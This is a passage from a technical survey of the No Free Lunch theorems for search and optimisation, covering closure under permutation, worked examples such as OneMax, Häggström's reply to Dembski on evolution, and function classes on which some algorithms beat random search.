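Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result*, expresses the condition in terms of what a search can learn. All algorithms tie if and only if, whatever the record so far, every unvisited point has the same probability of having any given value:

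P(f(x) = y | record) = P(f(x′) = y | record)

for all unvisited points x and x′ and all values y.

A block-uniform distribution allows more learning than the uniform distribution does, because the values seen so far may reveal a lot about the remaining ones. The baker with the randomly wired dial who has scored 1, 2 and 1 knows that the fourth loaf will score 3. But after a single loaf that scored 1, the baker has no reason to prefer any of the three remaining labels.

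McDermott adapts Culberson's adversary to this case. Instead of drawing each value afresh, the adversary draws tickets from a bag that starts with one for each point of X, and doesn't put them back. A search algorithm can keep track of the bag's contents as they change, but it still gets a random ticket whichever point it picks.

Streeter uses the condition to show how much one must believe in order to expect a tie. Suppose that two strings of genes have 98% of their material in common and two others have only 2% in common. Under the condition, the expected difference in value is the same for both pairs. (Streeter derives this from the fact that all points have the same average value, which is not enough. It does follow from the full condition, because every pair of points then has the same joint distribution of values.)

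In another of Streeter's examples, a search has evaluated 1,000 strings that start with one pattern, averaging 0.7, and 1,000 that start with another, averaging 0.3. Someone who accepts the condition must regard this gap as a coincidence, and has no reason to bet that the next string with the first pattern will beat the next one with the second. Streeter considers such a bet sensible for a wide variety of interesting problems, and concludes that anyone who rejects the condition has grounds for ignoring the theorem. That seems right insofar as the theorem no longer implies that all algorithms perform equally, but rejecting the condition is not enough to determine which algorithm to use.

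### Counting the closed sets

How common are closed sets? Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, counted them. A base class corresponds to a way of dividing the |X| points among the |Y| values, so the number of base classes is the binomial coefficient

C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|).

A closed set contains either all the functions in a base class or none of them. With B base classes, there are therefore 2^B − 1 non-empty closed sets, out of 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1 non-empty sets of functions.

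Four points and two values give five base classes and 31 closed sets out of 65,535, or about one in 2,100. The baker's four settings and three scores give 15 base classes and 32,767 closed sets out of about 2.4 × 10^24. Eight points and two values give nine base classes, so 511 of the 2^256 − 1 non-empty sets are closed, a fraction of about 4 × 10^-75. The published paper rounds this to 10^-74. The preprint that Igel and Toussaint circulated in 2001 mistakenly gives a figure far below 10^-170, though its own formula gives 4 × 10^-75.

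Igel and Toussaint conclude that, with a probability close to one, the theorem does not apply to a subset of all functions if that subset is chosen uniformly at random. Nobody chooses problems this way, because it amounts to tossing a coin for each of the 256 functions on eight points and keeping about half of them, with nothing in common.

Whitley and Watson object that every particular set of functions is extremely improbable under such a draw, including any set of applications we might care about. The eight functions with a single 1 form a closed set, and they are exactly as improbable as any eight functions picked to model a real engineering task. The rarity of closed sets therefore cannot rule out that the problems of interest form one. McDermott thinks the argument from rarity has much the same problem as the original theorem. The theorem averages uniformly over functions, the count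 averages uniformly over sets of functions, and in both cases most of what is averaged over is unnatural.

Igel and Toussaint make the corresponding claim about distributions, that a randomly chosen problem distribution has zero probability of being block-uniform. For example, an arbitrary distribution over the sixteen functions on four points has 15 free numbers, while a block-uniform one has only four, so the block-uniform distributions take up no volume in the space of all distributions. The same objection applies here, because nobody draws the distribution at random.

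A distribution can also be very close to block-uniform without meeting the condition exactly. If we shift 1% of a block-uniform distribution's probability to other functions, each algorithm's expected score changes by at most 1% of the range of possible scores. Two algorithms that tied before can then differ by at most 2% of that range. In the later review chapter *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Igel accepts that the difference may be negligible when the condition fails.

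Igel and Toussaint recognize that the counting argument leaves a gap, because the closed sets could still be the ones that matter in practice. They address it with a separate argument about the structure of practical problems. Such an argument can show that a given set is not closed, since one missing rearrangement is enough.

### Finding a hidden string of three bits

A small example shows what an algorithm can gain on a set that is not closed, and who pays for it. In the OneMax problem, the points are strings of bits, and the value of a string is the number of its bits that match a hidden target string. With three bits there are eight points and eight possible targets, so there are eight OneMax functions. Each has one point of value 3, three of value 2, three of value 1 and one of value 0. The base class with these counts has

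8! / (1! × 3! × 3! × 1!) = 1,120

functions, of which only eight are OneMax functions.

One simple hill climber starts at 000 and flips the bits one at a time from left to right, keeping each flip that improves the value and undoing the others. If the target is 101, the start has value 1, because only its middle bit matches. Flipping the first bit gives 100, with value 2, so the climber keeps the change. Flipping the second gives 110, with value 1, so it undoes that one. Flipping the third gives 101, with value 3, ending the search after four evaluations.

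The climber needs one evaluation for the start and one for each bit up to the last bit that has to change. Of the eight possible targets, it finds one in one evaluation, one in two evaluations, two in three evaluations and four in four evaluations. The average is (1 + 2 + 6 + 16)/8 = 25/8 = 3.125 evaluations. Random search needs (8 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 4.5 on average.

On other functions in the base class, the climber may have flipped all three bits without finding the point of value 3. Suppose it then visits the remaining four points in any order. Over the whole base class it must tie with random search, and the point of value 3 is equally likely to appear at each position in the trace. So the climber needs one evaluation to find that point on 140 functions, two on another 140, and so on up to eight. Subtracting the OneMax functions leaves the following counts.

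| Evaluations needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax functions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other functions | 139 | 139 | 138 | 136 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

The climber needs 1.375 fewer evaluations than random search on each OneMax function, or 11 fewer in total. On the other 1,112 functions in this base class, it needs about 4.51 evaluations on average, roughly 0.01 more than random search, and this offsets the whole gain. It still does better than random search on many of them. There are 65,536 functions from eight points to the four values, in 165 base classes, and the climber and random search also have equal averages within each of the other 164.

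An algorithm designed only for OneMax can do better still. For example, if the start has value 0, every bit is wrong, so the target must be 111. Using such deductions fully lowers the average to 21/8, or 2.625 evaluations. The hill climber makes no such deductions and, as McDermott remarks, nobody would call hill climbing specialised to OneMax, yet it beats random search there.

As the string gets longer, the climber's advantage on OneMax grows quickly, and its disadvantage on the other functions gets harder to notice. With ten bits, the same climber needs about 10 evaluations on average, and random search needs 512.5. There are now 1,024 OneMax functions, and the number of functions in their base class has more than 800 digits. The climber uses about half a million fewer evaluations in total on the OneMax functions and the same number more on the rest of the class, which is practically nothing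 per function. Those extra evaluations matter only if some of the other functions are problems of interest.

As Whitley and Watson state the general rule, if one algorithm beats another on some set of functions, the other wins on the rest of the smallest set closed under permutation that contains those functions. Their further claim that the loser is "equally and identically better" on another set of the same size is not true in general. In the three-point example, no single win of the adaptive rule is as large as its loss on the function 100.

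### Ties between a few algorithms

The theorems so far require every algorithm to tie on every performance measure, but a tie between two particular algorithms requires much less. Whitley and Rowe's focused No Free Lunch theorem shows that any chosen group of algorithms ties on some set of functions, which may be much smaller than a set closed under permutation.

For two algorithms, we can build a chain of functions over which both produce the same collection of traces. We start with a function, run the first algorithm on it, and find the function on which the second algorithm produces the same trace. We then repeat these steps from the new function until we return to the original one.

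In the three-point example, the fixed order's trace on the function 011 is 011, which the adaptive rule produces on 101. The fixed order's trace on 101 is 101, which the adaptive rule produces on 011, so the chain returns to 011 after two functions. The two algorithms tie on {011, 101} on every performance measure, although the set lacks 110 and so is not closed under permutation. For example, each needs three evaluations in total to find a 1 on both functions. A third algorithm that starts at point 3 needs only two, because it finds a 1 on its first evaluation of each function.

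Some chains take longer to close. The chain that starts with 001 runs through 100 and 010 before it returns, so it includes the whole base class. If we stopped at 100, the two algorithms would not tie. The fixed order's trace on 001 is the same as the adaptive rule's on 100, but over these two functions the fixed order needs four evaluations in total to find a 1 and the adaptive rule needs five. Igel's example of a two-function tie therefore requires the first algorithm's score on each function to equal the second algorithm's score on the other.

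Joyce and Herrmann's restricted-metric theorem, from a 2018 review of the subject, also limits the performance measures. This can make the set smaller again. Suppose that we only ask whether an algorithm finds a 1 within two evaluations. On the functions 001 and 100, the fixed order succeeds on 100 and fails on 001, and the adaptive rule does the reverse. They now tie on this pair, although they did not tie when we counted evaluations. (Igel's account of Whitley and Rowe's theorem already fixes a measure and a number of evaluations, so the line between the two theorems is less sharp there than in McDermott's.)

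These smaller sets seem to rule out a common reason for dismissing the theorem, which is that a closed set is so large that it probably includes some pathological functions nobody wants to solve. That is harder to say about a set of two functions. McDermott replies that the practical implications are no stronger than before. If an algorithm beats random search on some functions, the sharpened theorem already guarantees that it loses on others. The newer theorems identify some of those functions more precisely, but the published examples are toy problems, and McDermott knows of no one who has shown that the functions in such a set are of interest.

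The reply is convincing for a comparison with random search. For two working algorithms, the focused theorem also supports Igel's warning that they can have the same average performance on a set of problems that is far from closed. If a set is not closed, algorithms can differ in performance on it, but finding out whether two given algorithms do, and by how much, requires analyzing or testing them.

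## What follows from the uniform average and what does not

The uniform average gives every objective function the same weight, so it depends mostly on what most functions are like. For example, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. A function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each string can be written as a table of 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions.

Hardly any of these functions has a description much shorter than its table. A description, such as a computer program that prints the table, is a string of bits. There are fewer than 2^1,000,000 strings shorter than a million bits, and each describes at most one function. So fewer than one function in 2^48,000 has a description of under a million bits, even though a million bits is less than 5% shorter than the table. English (2000), in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*, gives the general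 rule that fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits.

A function without a short description has no pattern for a search to follow. Each 20-bit string has 20 neighbours, which differ from it in one bit. On almost every function, between 49.9% and 50.1% of neighbouring pairs have equal values, as if a coin toss had set the value of each string. Likewise, if we pick one of the 3^100 functions for the baker's oven with a hundred settings at random, the chance that the score never jumps between 1 and 3 from one setting to the next is about one in two billion.

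English also proves that a search program's full trace can be simpler than the function by at most roughly the length of the program. Suppose a program found every 1 before it evaluated any 0. Its full trace would be a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, which we could describe in about 20 bits by giving the number of 1s. But a program and its full trace determine the function, as in the proof of Theorem 1, so the program plus those 20 bits would describe the function. If the function has no description under a million bits, the program must be nearly that long. This argument applies to almost every function individually, whereas Theorem 1 is about averages.

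Good values are still easy to find. When half of the points have the value 1, a search needs about two evaluations to find one. When there are more than two possible values, 459 random evaluations have a 99% chance of including one of the best 1% of points, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. English concludes that on the vast majority of functions no strategy is better than visiting many points as fast as possible. Predicting the values at unvisited points is much harder, and guesses about a two-valued function are right only about half the time. Finding a single best point is also hard, and takes 524,288.5 evaluations on average in a space of 1,048,576 points.

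On a problem with structure, a solution in the best 1% may still be far from the optimum. In OneMax with 100 bits, a string with about 62 matching bits is already in the best 1%, while the simple hill climber described earlier matches all 100 in at most 101 evaluations.

### Wolpert and Macready's position

In their 1997 paper, Wolpert and Macready consider it certain that no practitioner's problems are uniformly distributed, and say they chose the uniform distribution for theoretical reasons. Wolpert (2012), in *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean*, adds that the theorems "in no sense" advocate such a distribution. The uniform distribution is a tool for comparing algorithms on different sets of functions, whichever functions arise in practice.

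They claim that, in practice, structure justifies the choice of an algorithm only if someone knows the structure and has built it into the algorithm. Suppose the baker learns that the oven's scores follow a pattern, but not which one. The baker should try the settings next to a good one if similar temperatures make similar loaves, but the settings two steps away if good and bad settings alternate. Knowing only that there is a pattern gives no reason to prefer either plan. Likewise, showing that P(f) is not uniform is not enough to determine which algorithm to use.

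### Averaging over problem distributions

A second theorem supports this claim by averaging over problem distributions instead of functions. In the three-point example, suppose one of the seven functions containing a 1 comes up half the time, and each of the other six one time in twelve. If the frequent function is 001, 010 or 011, the adaptive rule needs fewer evaluations on average than the fixed order. If it is 100 or 101, the fixed order needs fewer, and if it is 110 or 111, the two tie.

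None of these seven distributions is uniform. But someone who considers all seven equally likely should expect to need 11/7 evaluations with either algorithm, because the overall probability of meeting any given function is

(1/2 + 6 × 1/12)/7 = 1/7.

The general proof, which Wolpert sets out in an appendix, has the same form. A problem distribution is a list of |Y|^N non-negative numbers that add up to 1, where N is again the number of points. Let ⟨ ⟩ stand for an even average over all such lists. An algorithm's expected performance under P is the inner product of P(f) with its scores on the individual functions. Only P(f) varies from one distribution to another, so

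⟨Σ_f P(f) E(Φ | f, m, a)⟩ = Σ_f ⟨P(f)⟩ E(Φ | f, m, a).

Swapping the labels of two functions leaves the set of all distributions unchanged, so ⟨P(f)⟩, the average of P(f) over that set, must be the same for every f. There are |Y|^N functions and their probabilities add up to 1, so ⟨P(f)⟩ equals 1/|Y|^N. Averaging an algorithm's performance over all distributions therefore gives its uniform average over functions, which is the same for every algorithm. An algorithm that does better than another under some set of distributions must do correspondingly worse, on average, under the others.

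Wolpert and Macready infer that the uniform distribution is "typical", not pathological, in making algorithms indistinguishable. A short calculation supports this. If the scores of two algorithms typically differ by D on a single function, their expected scores typically differ by only about D/√n under a distribution drawn evenly from all distributions over n functions. For the baker's 81 functions this is D/9, and for the functions on 20 bits it is D/2^524,288. Igel and Toussaint pointed out that a randomly drawn distribution is almost never exactly block-uniform, but with this many functions the algorithms still practically tie.

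The calculation also shows a weakness of the second theorem. An evenly drawn distribution spreads its probability over an enormous number of functions, nearly all without a pattern. Distributions that favour smooth functions are about as badly outnumbered in the second average as smooth functions are in the first, so anyone who thinks the first average is irrelevant to real problems has the same reason to dismiss the second. The theorem still shows, more modestly, that "not uniform" is too vague a description of P(f) to choose an algorithm by.

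### The uniform distribution as a modelling assumption

Häggström (2006), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, objects to giving the uniform distribution any special status. It is one model among many. It treats the value at each point as independent of all the others, and models that do this rarely describe physical or biological systems well.

Häggström (2005), in the preprint *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, shows how strong the assumption is with a thought experiment much like Streeter's. Even if we observed 1,000 pairs of neighbouring points whose values were nearly equal within each pair but very different between pairs, the values in the next pair would be as likely to differ as before we observed any. Giving every function equal weight therefore amounts to near certainty that the values of neighbouring points are unrelated, even though it may look open-minded.

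The computer scientist Marcus Hutter dismisses the theorem as a "myth" with little practical implication. According to McDermott, Hutter argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) that people want to optimise functions from real problems and seldom care about the maximum of "white noise functions". Hutter thinks that assuming the world has some structure is at least as safe as assuming that classical logic is good for reasoning about it.

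One can also replace the uniform distribution with another explicit one. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) uses a distribution that favours functions that short programs can compute. Wolpert points out that a similar proposal for learning simply assumes a different P(f), which is consistent with the theorem.

McDermott goes further and argues that general-purpose algorithms may already suit the problems of interest, quoting English's 1996 remark that "hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems." Researchers design algorithms with some idea of what real problems are like, then keep and vary the ones that seem to work and drop the rest. After decades of this, the surviving algorithms may fit real problems in ways nobody has written down.

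McDermott therefore denies that anyone has to know or state a problem's structure to beat random search on it. How well an algorithm performs does not depend on what its user knows. This is true, but it contradicts Wolpert and Macready less directly than McDermott suggests, because their claim is about what justifies choosing an algorithm and McDermott's is about how well it will perform.

McDermott uses the anthropic principle to explain why real problems should have structure. The principle is that we can only observe a universe in which observers could arise. Evolution works only if small changes to an organism usually have small effects, so observers would not have evolved in a universe without exploitable regularities.

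The argument from our existence is a weaker answer to Wolpert than it seems, because our existence is evidence only about the past. Under a uniform distribution over possible universes, no record of the past changes the odds on what comes next, even if the record includes the evolution of observers. The argument therefore persuades only people who already expect regularities to continue. Nearly everyone does, so this weakness matters more in philosophy than in engineering.

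### Past success as a reason to expect more

Suppose a hill climber has beaten random search on 50 scheduling problems from one factory. For Wolpert, this is a reason to use it on the 51st only under some assumption about P(f) that connects the 51st problem with the first 50. He gives the example of two professors whose past record of wins and losses might reverse. McDermott agrees that a claim about new problems needs support, but holds that researchers can assume, without arguing for it in every paper, that problems of interest have enough structure for well-known algorithms to beat random search on average.

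Wolpert and Macready raise a similar doubt about choosing between algorithms by their results so far on a single function. Suppose two algorithms have each evaluated the same function m times, and the user can continue with only one. Wolpert and Macready prove that, for any function, continuing with the one that has found the better value does no better than continuing with the other, if we average over all pairs of algorithms that would have produced the same two records.

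This is because the first m evaluations show how an algorithm responds to only m records, and the average over "all algorithms" covers every possible response to the others. Under that average, an algorithm's past choices can't be used to predict its future ones. This doesn't hold for hill climbing, which applies the same rule at every step. Wolpert and Macready conclude that the sensible rule requires an assumption about how the algorithms are related to the function, and that no assumption about P(f) alone is enough.

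McDermott's general assumption that nearby points tend to have similar values is a fair reason to expect a hill climber to beat random search on the factory's next problem. It does not help anyone choose between two evolutionary algorithms that both exploit this similarity. Wolpert seems right that such a choice requires a more specific assumption.

### Success on one application and failure on another

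The No Free Lunch theorem holds on a fixed search space, and McDermott points out that two applications usually have different ones. For example, planning a delivery round means searching through orders of stops, while fitting a formula to data means searching through formulas. The theorem therefore doesn't connect an algorithm's results on the first with its results on the second, although people often infer from it that an algorithm which does well on one application must do badly on another.

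The same is true of problems of different sizes. McDermott cites a study of factory scheduling by Watson and colleagues, in which algorithms beat random search on artificial problems but not on realistic ones. Watson and colleagues used the theorem to discuss why, but the two kinds of problem had different sizes and so different search spaces. The theorem would hold on a single large space defined to contain both, but only for algorithms that search that large space, and theirs did not.

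An algorithm that beats random search on one application need not do worse than random search on another, even when both have the same search space. It could beat random search on both vehicle routing and satisfiability, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Its losses could all fall on functions that nobody wants to optimise, as in the OneMax example, where they are spread over a vast number of other functions.

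### Different winners on different problems

Another common mistake is to treat mixed results as confirmation of the theorem. McDermott quotes a traffic simulation study by Ciuffo and Punzo, who found that the performance of algorithms varied considerably over 42 experiments. They concluded that this proved the theorem valid in their field. But the theorem has a mathematical proof, so its truth doesn't depend on experiments. If one algorithm had performed best in all 42, the theorem would still be true, and that algorithm would do worse than others on other functions.

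In *Searching for a Practical Evidence of the No Free Lunch Theorems*, Oltean (2021) looked for functions that reverse a given ranking of algorithms. Each function assigned one of 256 possible values to each of the 65,536 strings of 16 bits, and the goal was to find a string with a low value. Each of the sixteen algorithms mutated its current string, kept the better of the old and new strings, and did not count repeats. The algorithms differed in the number of mutations per step, from one to sixteen, and Oltean regards the version with sixteen as random search.

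Oltean found the functions with another evolutionary algorithm, which evolved whole tables of values. It scored each table by how far one algorithm beat another on it, averaged over 100 runs. For each of the 240 ordered pairs, it found functions on which the first algorithm beat the second. Random search therefore beat each of the fifteen other algorithms on some function, though each function was evolved against only one of them. Random search's average margin over the one-mutation algorithm was about twice the margin in the reverse comparison.

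The functions on which random search beat the one-mutation algorithm look much like noise. Oltean treated each as a curve over the numbers from 0 to 65,535 and found that an average of 23,127 points per function were lower than both neighbours. A function drawn uniformly at random has about 21,700 such points, so the evolved functions are slightly more jagged than noise.

In a separate experiment, Oltean allowed only formulas built from a variable x with addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines and exponentials. The method found a suitable formula for only four of the six ordered pairs it tried. For example, it found a formula on which an algorithm with larger random steps beat one with smaller steps, but none on which the algorithm with smaller steps won. The method ran for just ten generations, so the failures are only weak evidence that a ranking is harder to reverse with a simple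 formula than with an arbitrary table.

### Special-purpose and general-purpose algorithms

Whitley and Watson conclude from the theorem that developing search algorithms means building special-purpose methods for particular applications. McDermott attributes this reading to the word "domain", which means any subset of the possible functions in the mathematics but ordinarily means an area of application, such as vehicle routing or bioinformatics. An algorithm has to suit a subset to beat random search on it, but that subset may include functions from many applications. For example, functions on which neighbouring points have similar values could occur in all of them.

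Knowledge of the application often helps a great deal. Branch and bound, for example, uses the fact that a route's length is the sum of the lengths of its legs. McDermott accepts that using such knowledge is good advice. The evidence for this advice comes from experience with such methods, and it would be good advice even without the theorem.

The theorem also allows a new general-purpose algorithm to be an improvement, depending on what "general-purpose" means. It rules out an algorithm that is better than random search on average over all functions, and McDermott compares claims of that kind with perpetual motion machines. But an algorithm could beat all others on every problem of interest without contradicting the theorem. That would be astonishing, and McDermott considers it unlikely because of the empirical record. Yuen and Zhang reach a similar conclusion about likelihood from the theorem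 itself. McDermott objects that a theorem whose conditions do not hold does not give even weak evidence for its conclusion.

Some researchers instead use the theorem to defend a new algorithm with mixed results. McDermott gives the example of Lam and Li, who write that, by the theorem, their method inspired by chemical reactions must equal the others on average but can outperform them all when matched to the right type of problem. Even random search does better than a given rival on some functions, so the theorem gives the new method no particular support.

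One algorithm can also be safer than another even when their averages are equal. In the three-point example, the adaptive rule loses to the fixed order by a large margin on the function 100 and never wins by as much. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a large loss against the alternative could choose the fixed order without knowing P(f).

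### Evolution by natural selection

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch* to argue that natural selection cannot produce complex organisms. He treats DNA sequences as the points of the search space, and the value of each is the fitness of the organism it would produce. Trying sequences at random would practically never produce a complex organism. Häggström agrees with this and estimates that it would take at least 10^1000 attempts. By the theorem, natural selection does no better on average than random search. Dembski concludes that if natural selection has done better, an intelligent designer must have fitted the fitness function to it.

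Wolpert replied in 2002 that Dembski's treatment of the theorems was "written in jello". According to Häggström, this reply is the source of the objection that the theorem does not cover species that evolve together. He finds the objection unconvincing because a version of the theorem that covers them is easy to devise.

Häggström himself objects to the uniform distribution, under which fitness values are independent. If they were, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as putting together a new genome at random, and at the human mutation rate none of us would be alive. In reality, similar DNA sequences tend to have similar fitness. Häggström sees no need for a designer to explain this, since similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature.

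In *Bernoulli's Principle of Insufficient Reason and Conservation of Information in Computer Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) defend the uniform distribution as the right choice when there is no prior knowledge at all. Biologists do have prior knowledge. They know, for example, that most single-letter mutations in humans have no detectable effect on fitness.

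## Function classes on which some algorithms do better

Biologists can rule out some fitness functions from what they know about mutations, and a baker may similarly know that the score never changes by more than one point between neighbouring settings. Of the 81 functions on the four-setting oven, 41 obey this rule. These 41 functions are not closed under permutation, because the scores (1, 2, 3, 3) obey the rule and their rearrangement (1, 3, 2, 3) does not.

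By the sharpened theorem, some pair of algorithms must now differ on some performance measure. Suppose bakers A and B each have time for two loaves, want one that scores 3, and bake the first at 200 °C. If the first loaf scores 1, neither 180 nor 220 can score 3, so A tries 240 next. If it scores 2, A tries 180. B tries 220 in both cases. A finds a 3 on 19 of the 41 functions, and B finds one on 16.

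The other 40 functions all contain a jump of two points. This set is not closed either, and B wins on it by 29 to 26. So which baker does better depends on which functions are missing.

### Limits on steepness and on local minima

Igel and Toussaint prove that two common kinds of restriction break closure under permutation. Both rely on a neighbourhood, a rule that makes some pairs of points neighbours but not others. Permutations do not preserve such a rule, because some permutation moves two neighbours to points that are not neighbours.

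The steepness of a function is the largest difference in value between two neighbouring points, and its range is the largest difference between any two points. Suppose every function in a set has a steepness below some limit, and one of them, g, has a range at or above that limit. Some permutation moves g's highest and lowest values to neighbouring points. The rearranged function's steepness equals g's range, which is at or above the limit, so the set contains g but not this rearrangement.

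A hill climber looking for low values can get stuck at a local minimum, a point whose value is lower than those of all its neighbours. On strings of three bits, where neighbours differ in one bit, a function can have at most four local minima. The function that is 0 on strings with an even number of 1s and 1 elsewhere has all four. The function that is 0 on strings starting with 0 and 1 elsewhere has none, because every string with value 0 has neighbours with value 0. Both functions have four 0s and four 1s, so they belong to the same base class. A set that includes the second function but allows at most three local minima must leave out the first, so it is not closed. The general proof works the same way. A closed set would have to include the rearrangement with the most local minima, which the limit excludes.

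However, a class can fail to be closed because only a few functions are missing. On strings of 20 bits, a function with values 0 and 1 can have up to 524,288 local minima, and only two functions have that many. Requiring fewer local minima excludes just those two of the 2^1,048,576 functions, so all algorithms still perform almost equally. The baker's rule against jumps is far stricter. On the oven with a hundred settings, only about one function in two billion satisfies it, so some algorithms can have a much larger advantage.

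### Round trips that share legs

In combinatorial problems, such as routing and scheduling, the structure often comes from how the objective function adds up its parts. Koehler (2007), in *Conditions that Obviate the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, derived conditions that a class of such problems must meet for all algorithms to perform equally well. Checking that a class fails these conditions is often simple. Koehler applied them to three common classes and found that only trivial subclasses met them.

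The travelling salesman problem with five cities has ten distances and 12 round trips. Each trip uses five of the ten legs, and the other five always form another round trip, so the lengths of the two trips add up to the sum of all ten distances. Once a search has evaluated both trips in one such pair, it has this sum, and the length of any further trip also gives the length of its partner. Seven evaluations are therefore enough to work out all 12 lengths, and the search needs at most eight to reach a shortest trip, while random search may need all 12.

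Relabelling the cities is not enough for closure. It keeps the pairs together, because two trips with no leg in common still have none under the new names. Reassigning the 12 lengths arbitrarily splits the pairs, so their sums no longer match.

Maps with four cities are an exception. Each has only three round trips that visit every city, and relabelling the cities can put the three lengths in any order. If all relabellings of a map are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average.

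### Following good points along a line

To show that an algorithm has an advantage, one has to name both the algorithm and a class of functions on which it does better. Christensen and Oppacher (2001) did this in *What can we learn from no free lunch?* with SubMedian-Seeker, an algorithm that looks for points whose values are in the better half of all values. The points lie in a line, and the algorithm starts at a random one. Whenever it finds a point with a value in the better half, it evaluates the next point along the line. Otherwise it jumps to a random point.

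This works less well the more often a bad setting follows a good one. Suppose the baker's hundred settings all have different scores, and the 50 good ones, those in the better half, form five separate blocks of ten. Then 45 of the 50 have another good setting after them, so a step forward from a good setting lands on a good one 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random setting. The advantage disappears when 25 of the good settings have a bad one after them. If good and bad settings alternate, a step forward from a good setting always lands on a bad one.

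Christensen and Oppacher argue that the algorithm will be effective on many, perhaps most, functions of interest to optimisation researchers. But effective here means finding many points with better-than-median values, whereas most users want one very good point. The algorithm must also know the median or estimate it from a sample.

Whitley and Rowe generalised the method to thresholds other than the median. According to Jiang and Chen (2011), Whitley and Rowe's version beats random search on uniformly sampled polynomials. A polynomial of degree ten can cross any given level at most ten times, so on a line of a thousand points its good points form a few long blocks.

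In *Subthreshold-seeking local search* (2006), Whitley and Rowe also give conditions under which ordinary local search behaves this way when numbers are encoded in standard binary or Gray code. In standard binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a search that flips one bit at a time cannot step directly from one to the other. In a Gray code, consecutive numbers differ in a single bit, so the search can move between them in one flip.

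### When a neighbour is a better bet than a random point

Most local search tries random neighbours of the current solution. If the solution is a round trip, for example, a neighbour could be the same trip with two legs replaced. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (Wallace, 2021) gives conditions under which a random neighbour is more likely than a random point in the whole space to improve on the current solution, meaning to have a lower value.

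One condition is similarity. A neighbour must be more likely than a random point to have a cost close to the current one, and this extra likelihood must shrink as the difference in cost grows. Among neighbours at any given difference, the share that are better must be at least as large as in the whole space. The other main condition is scarcity, meaning that costs become rarer towards the optimum. The search must also start from a fairly good solution, no more than halfway from the optimum to the cost at which the thinning out begins. (A further condition prevents too many neighbours from having exactly the same cost.)

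Nearly every random point is much worse than a good solution. When neighbouring points have similar values, a good solution's neighbours are less likely to be much worse and more likely to be close in value, including slightly better. The scarcity of good solutions alone would not help local search. Wallace notes that good solutions are exactly as scarce in the class of all rearrangements of a single problem as in the original, yet no local search can beat random search on that class.

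One of Wallace's examples has 50 true-or-false variables and 100 conditions, each involving two variables. Each variable appears in four conditions, and the cost of a solution is the number of conditions it violates, most commonly 25. If the current solution violates ten, a random solution has only a 0.004% chance of violating fewer. Flipping one variable in the current solution has about a 13% chance of lowering the cost, if we treat the four conditions containing that variable as independent. Each of the four has about a 10% chance of being violated, in which case the flip repairs it. If the condition is satisfied, the flip breaks it one time in three.

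Wallace gives this last probability as 76%, but that is the probability that the flip makes the solution worse, calculated on the mistaken assumption that a flip breaks a satisfied condition half the time. The corrected figure still favours the neighbour by a factor of about 3,000.

A higher chance of improvement does not always mean a larger average improvement. In an artificial problem with 200 equally common costs, Wallace considers a search at a point with cost 30, whose neighbours' costs differ from it by at most 1. One step to a neighbour improves the cost by 0.33 on average, while one random draw improves it by 2.32. The advantage of local search builds up over many steps. When neighbours' costs differ by up to 5, local search needs about 42 steps on average to get from cost 50 to the optimum, while random search needs 200.

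Wallace also proves a general theorem about such sequences of steps, under slightly stronger conditions. Its model has no local optima, which means the search can always find a better neighbour if it keeps trying. Real searches get stuck at local optima, so the theorem explains why moving to better neighbours helps but does not guarantee that a hill climber reaches the best point.

### Functions with short descriptions

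One can limit the length of a function's description instead of assuming anything about neighbours. Streeter considers an evolutionary algorithm that searches strings of 500 bytes and gives each a four-byte value. A table of all the values would take 2^4005 bits, which no computer could store, while the program that calculates them may take up tens of megabytes. Any function that people can evaluate with software must therefore have a description far shorter than its table.

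Streeter proves that the set of functions with descriptions of at most k bits is not closed under permutation for a wide range of k. For example, a very short program can compute the function that returns the last bit of a 16-bit string, so the set includes this function for any reasonable k. Half of the function's 65,536 values are 0 and half are 1, so they can be rearranged in about 2^65,527 ways. A closed set would have to include every rearrangement, but there are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, which is too few if k is below about 65,500 bits, or 8 kilobytes. For functions from 32-byte strings to one-byte values, the same argument works for k up to about 9 × 10^77 bits.

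The proof works by counting programs and does not identify any algorithm that does better. Streeter acknowledges that it does not show that any algorithm beats random search, or that the difference appears on a measure people normally use.

However, an algorithm does not necessarily have an advantage just because the functions have short descriptions. Functions with a single good point, such as those for guessing a PIN, are all simple, but the set of all such functions is closed under permutation. There are 1,048,576 of them on strings of 20 bits, and a limit on description length that admits the one with the longest description admits them all. The larger set of all functions within the limit is not closed, but it contains this closed set, on which no algorithm has an advantage over another.

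### The universal distribution

A limit treats all functions below it alike. Streeter's other class of problems gives simpler functions more weight, using what is known as the universal distribution. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter study it in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the table of f, given X and Y. Then

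P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K(f)),

so each extra bit halves a function's probability. Up to a constant factor, this is the distribution we get by feeding coin tosses to a computer as a program and looking at which function it prints.

Everitt and colleagues prove that algorithms do not all perform equally well under this distribution once the search space is large enough. A program of fixed length can describe a function whose single good point is the first in the space, but if that point is a string with no pattern, the program needs roughly log₂|X| bits. The two functions belong to the same base class but have different probabilities, so the distribution is not block-uniform. With a longer proof, they show that algorithms also differ in the average number of evaluations needed to find a maximum, a measure used in practice.

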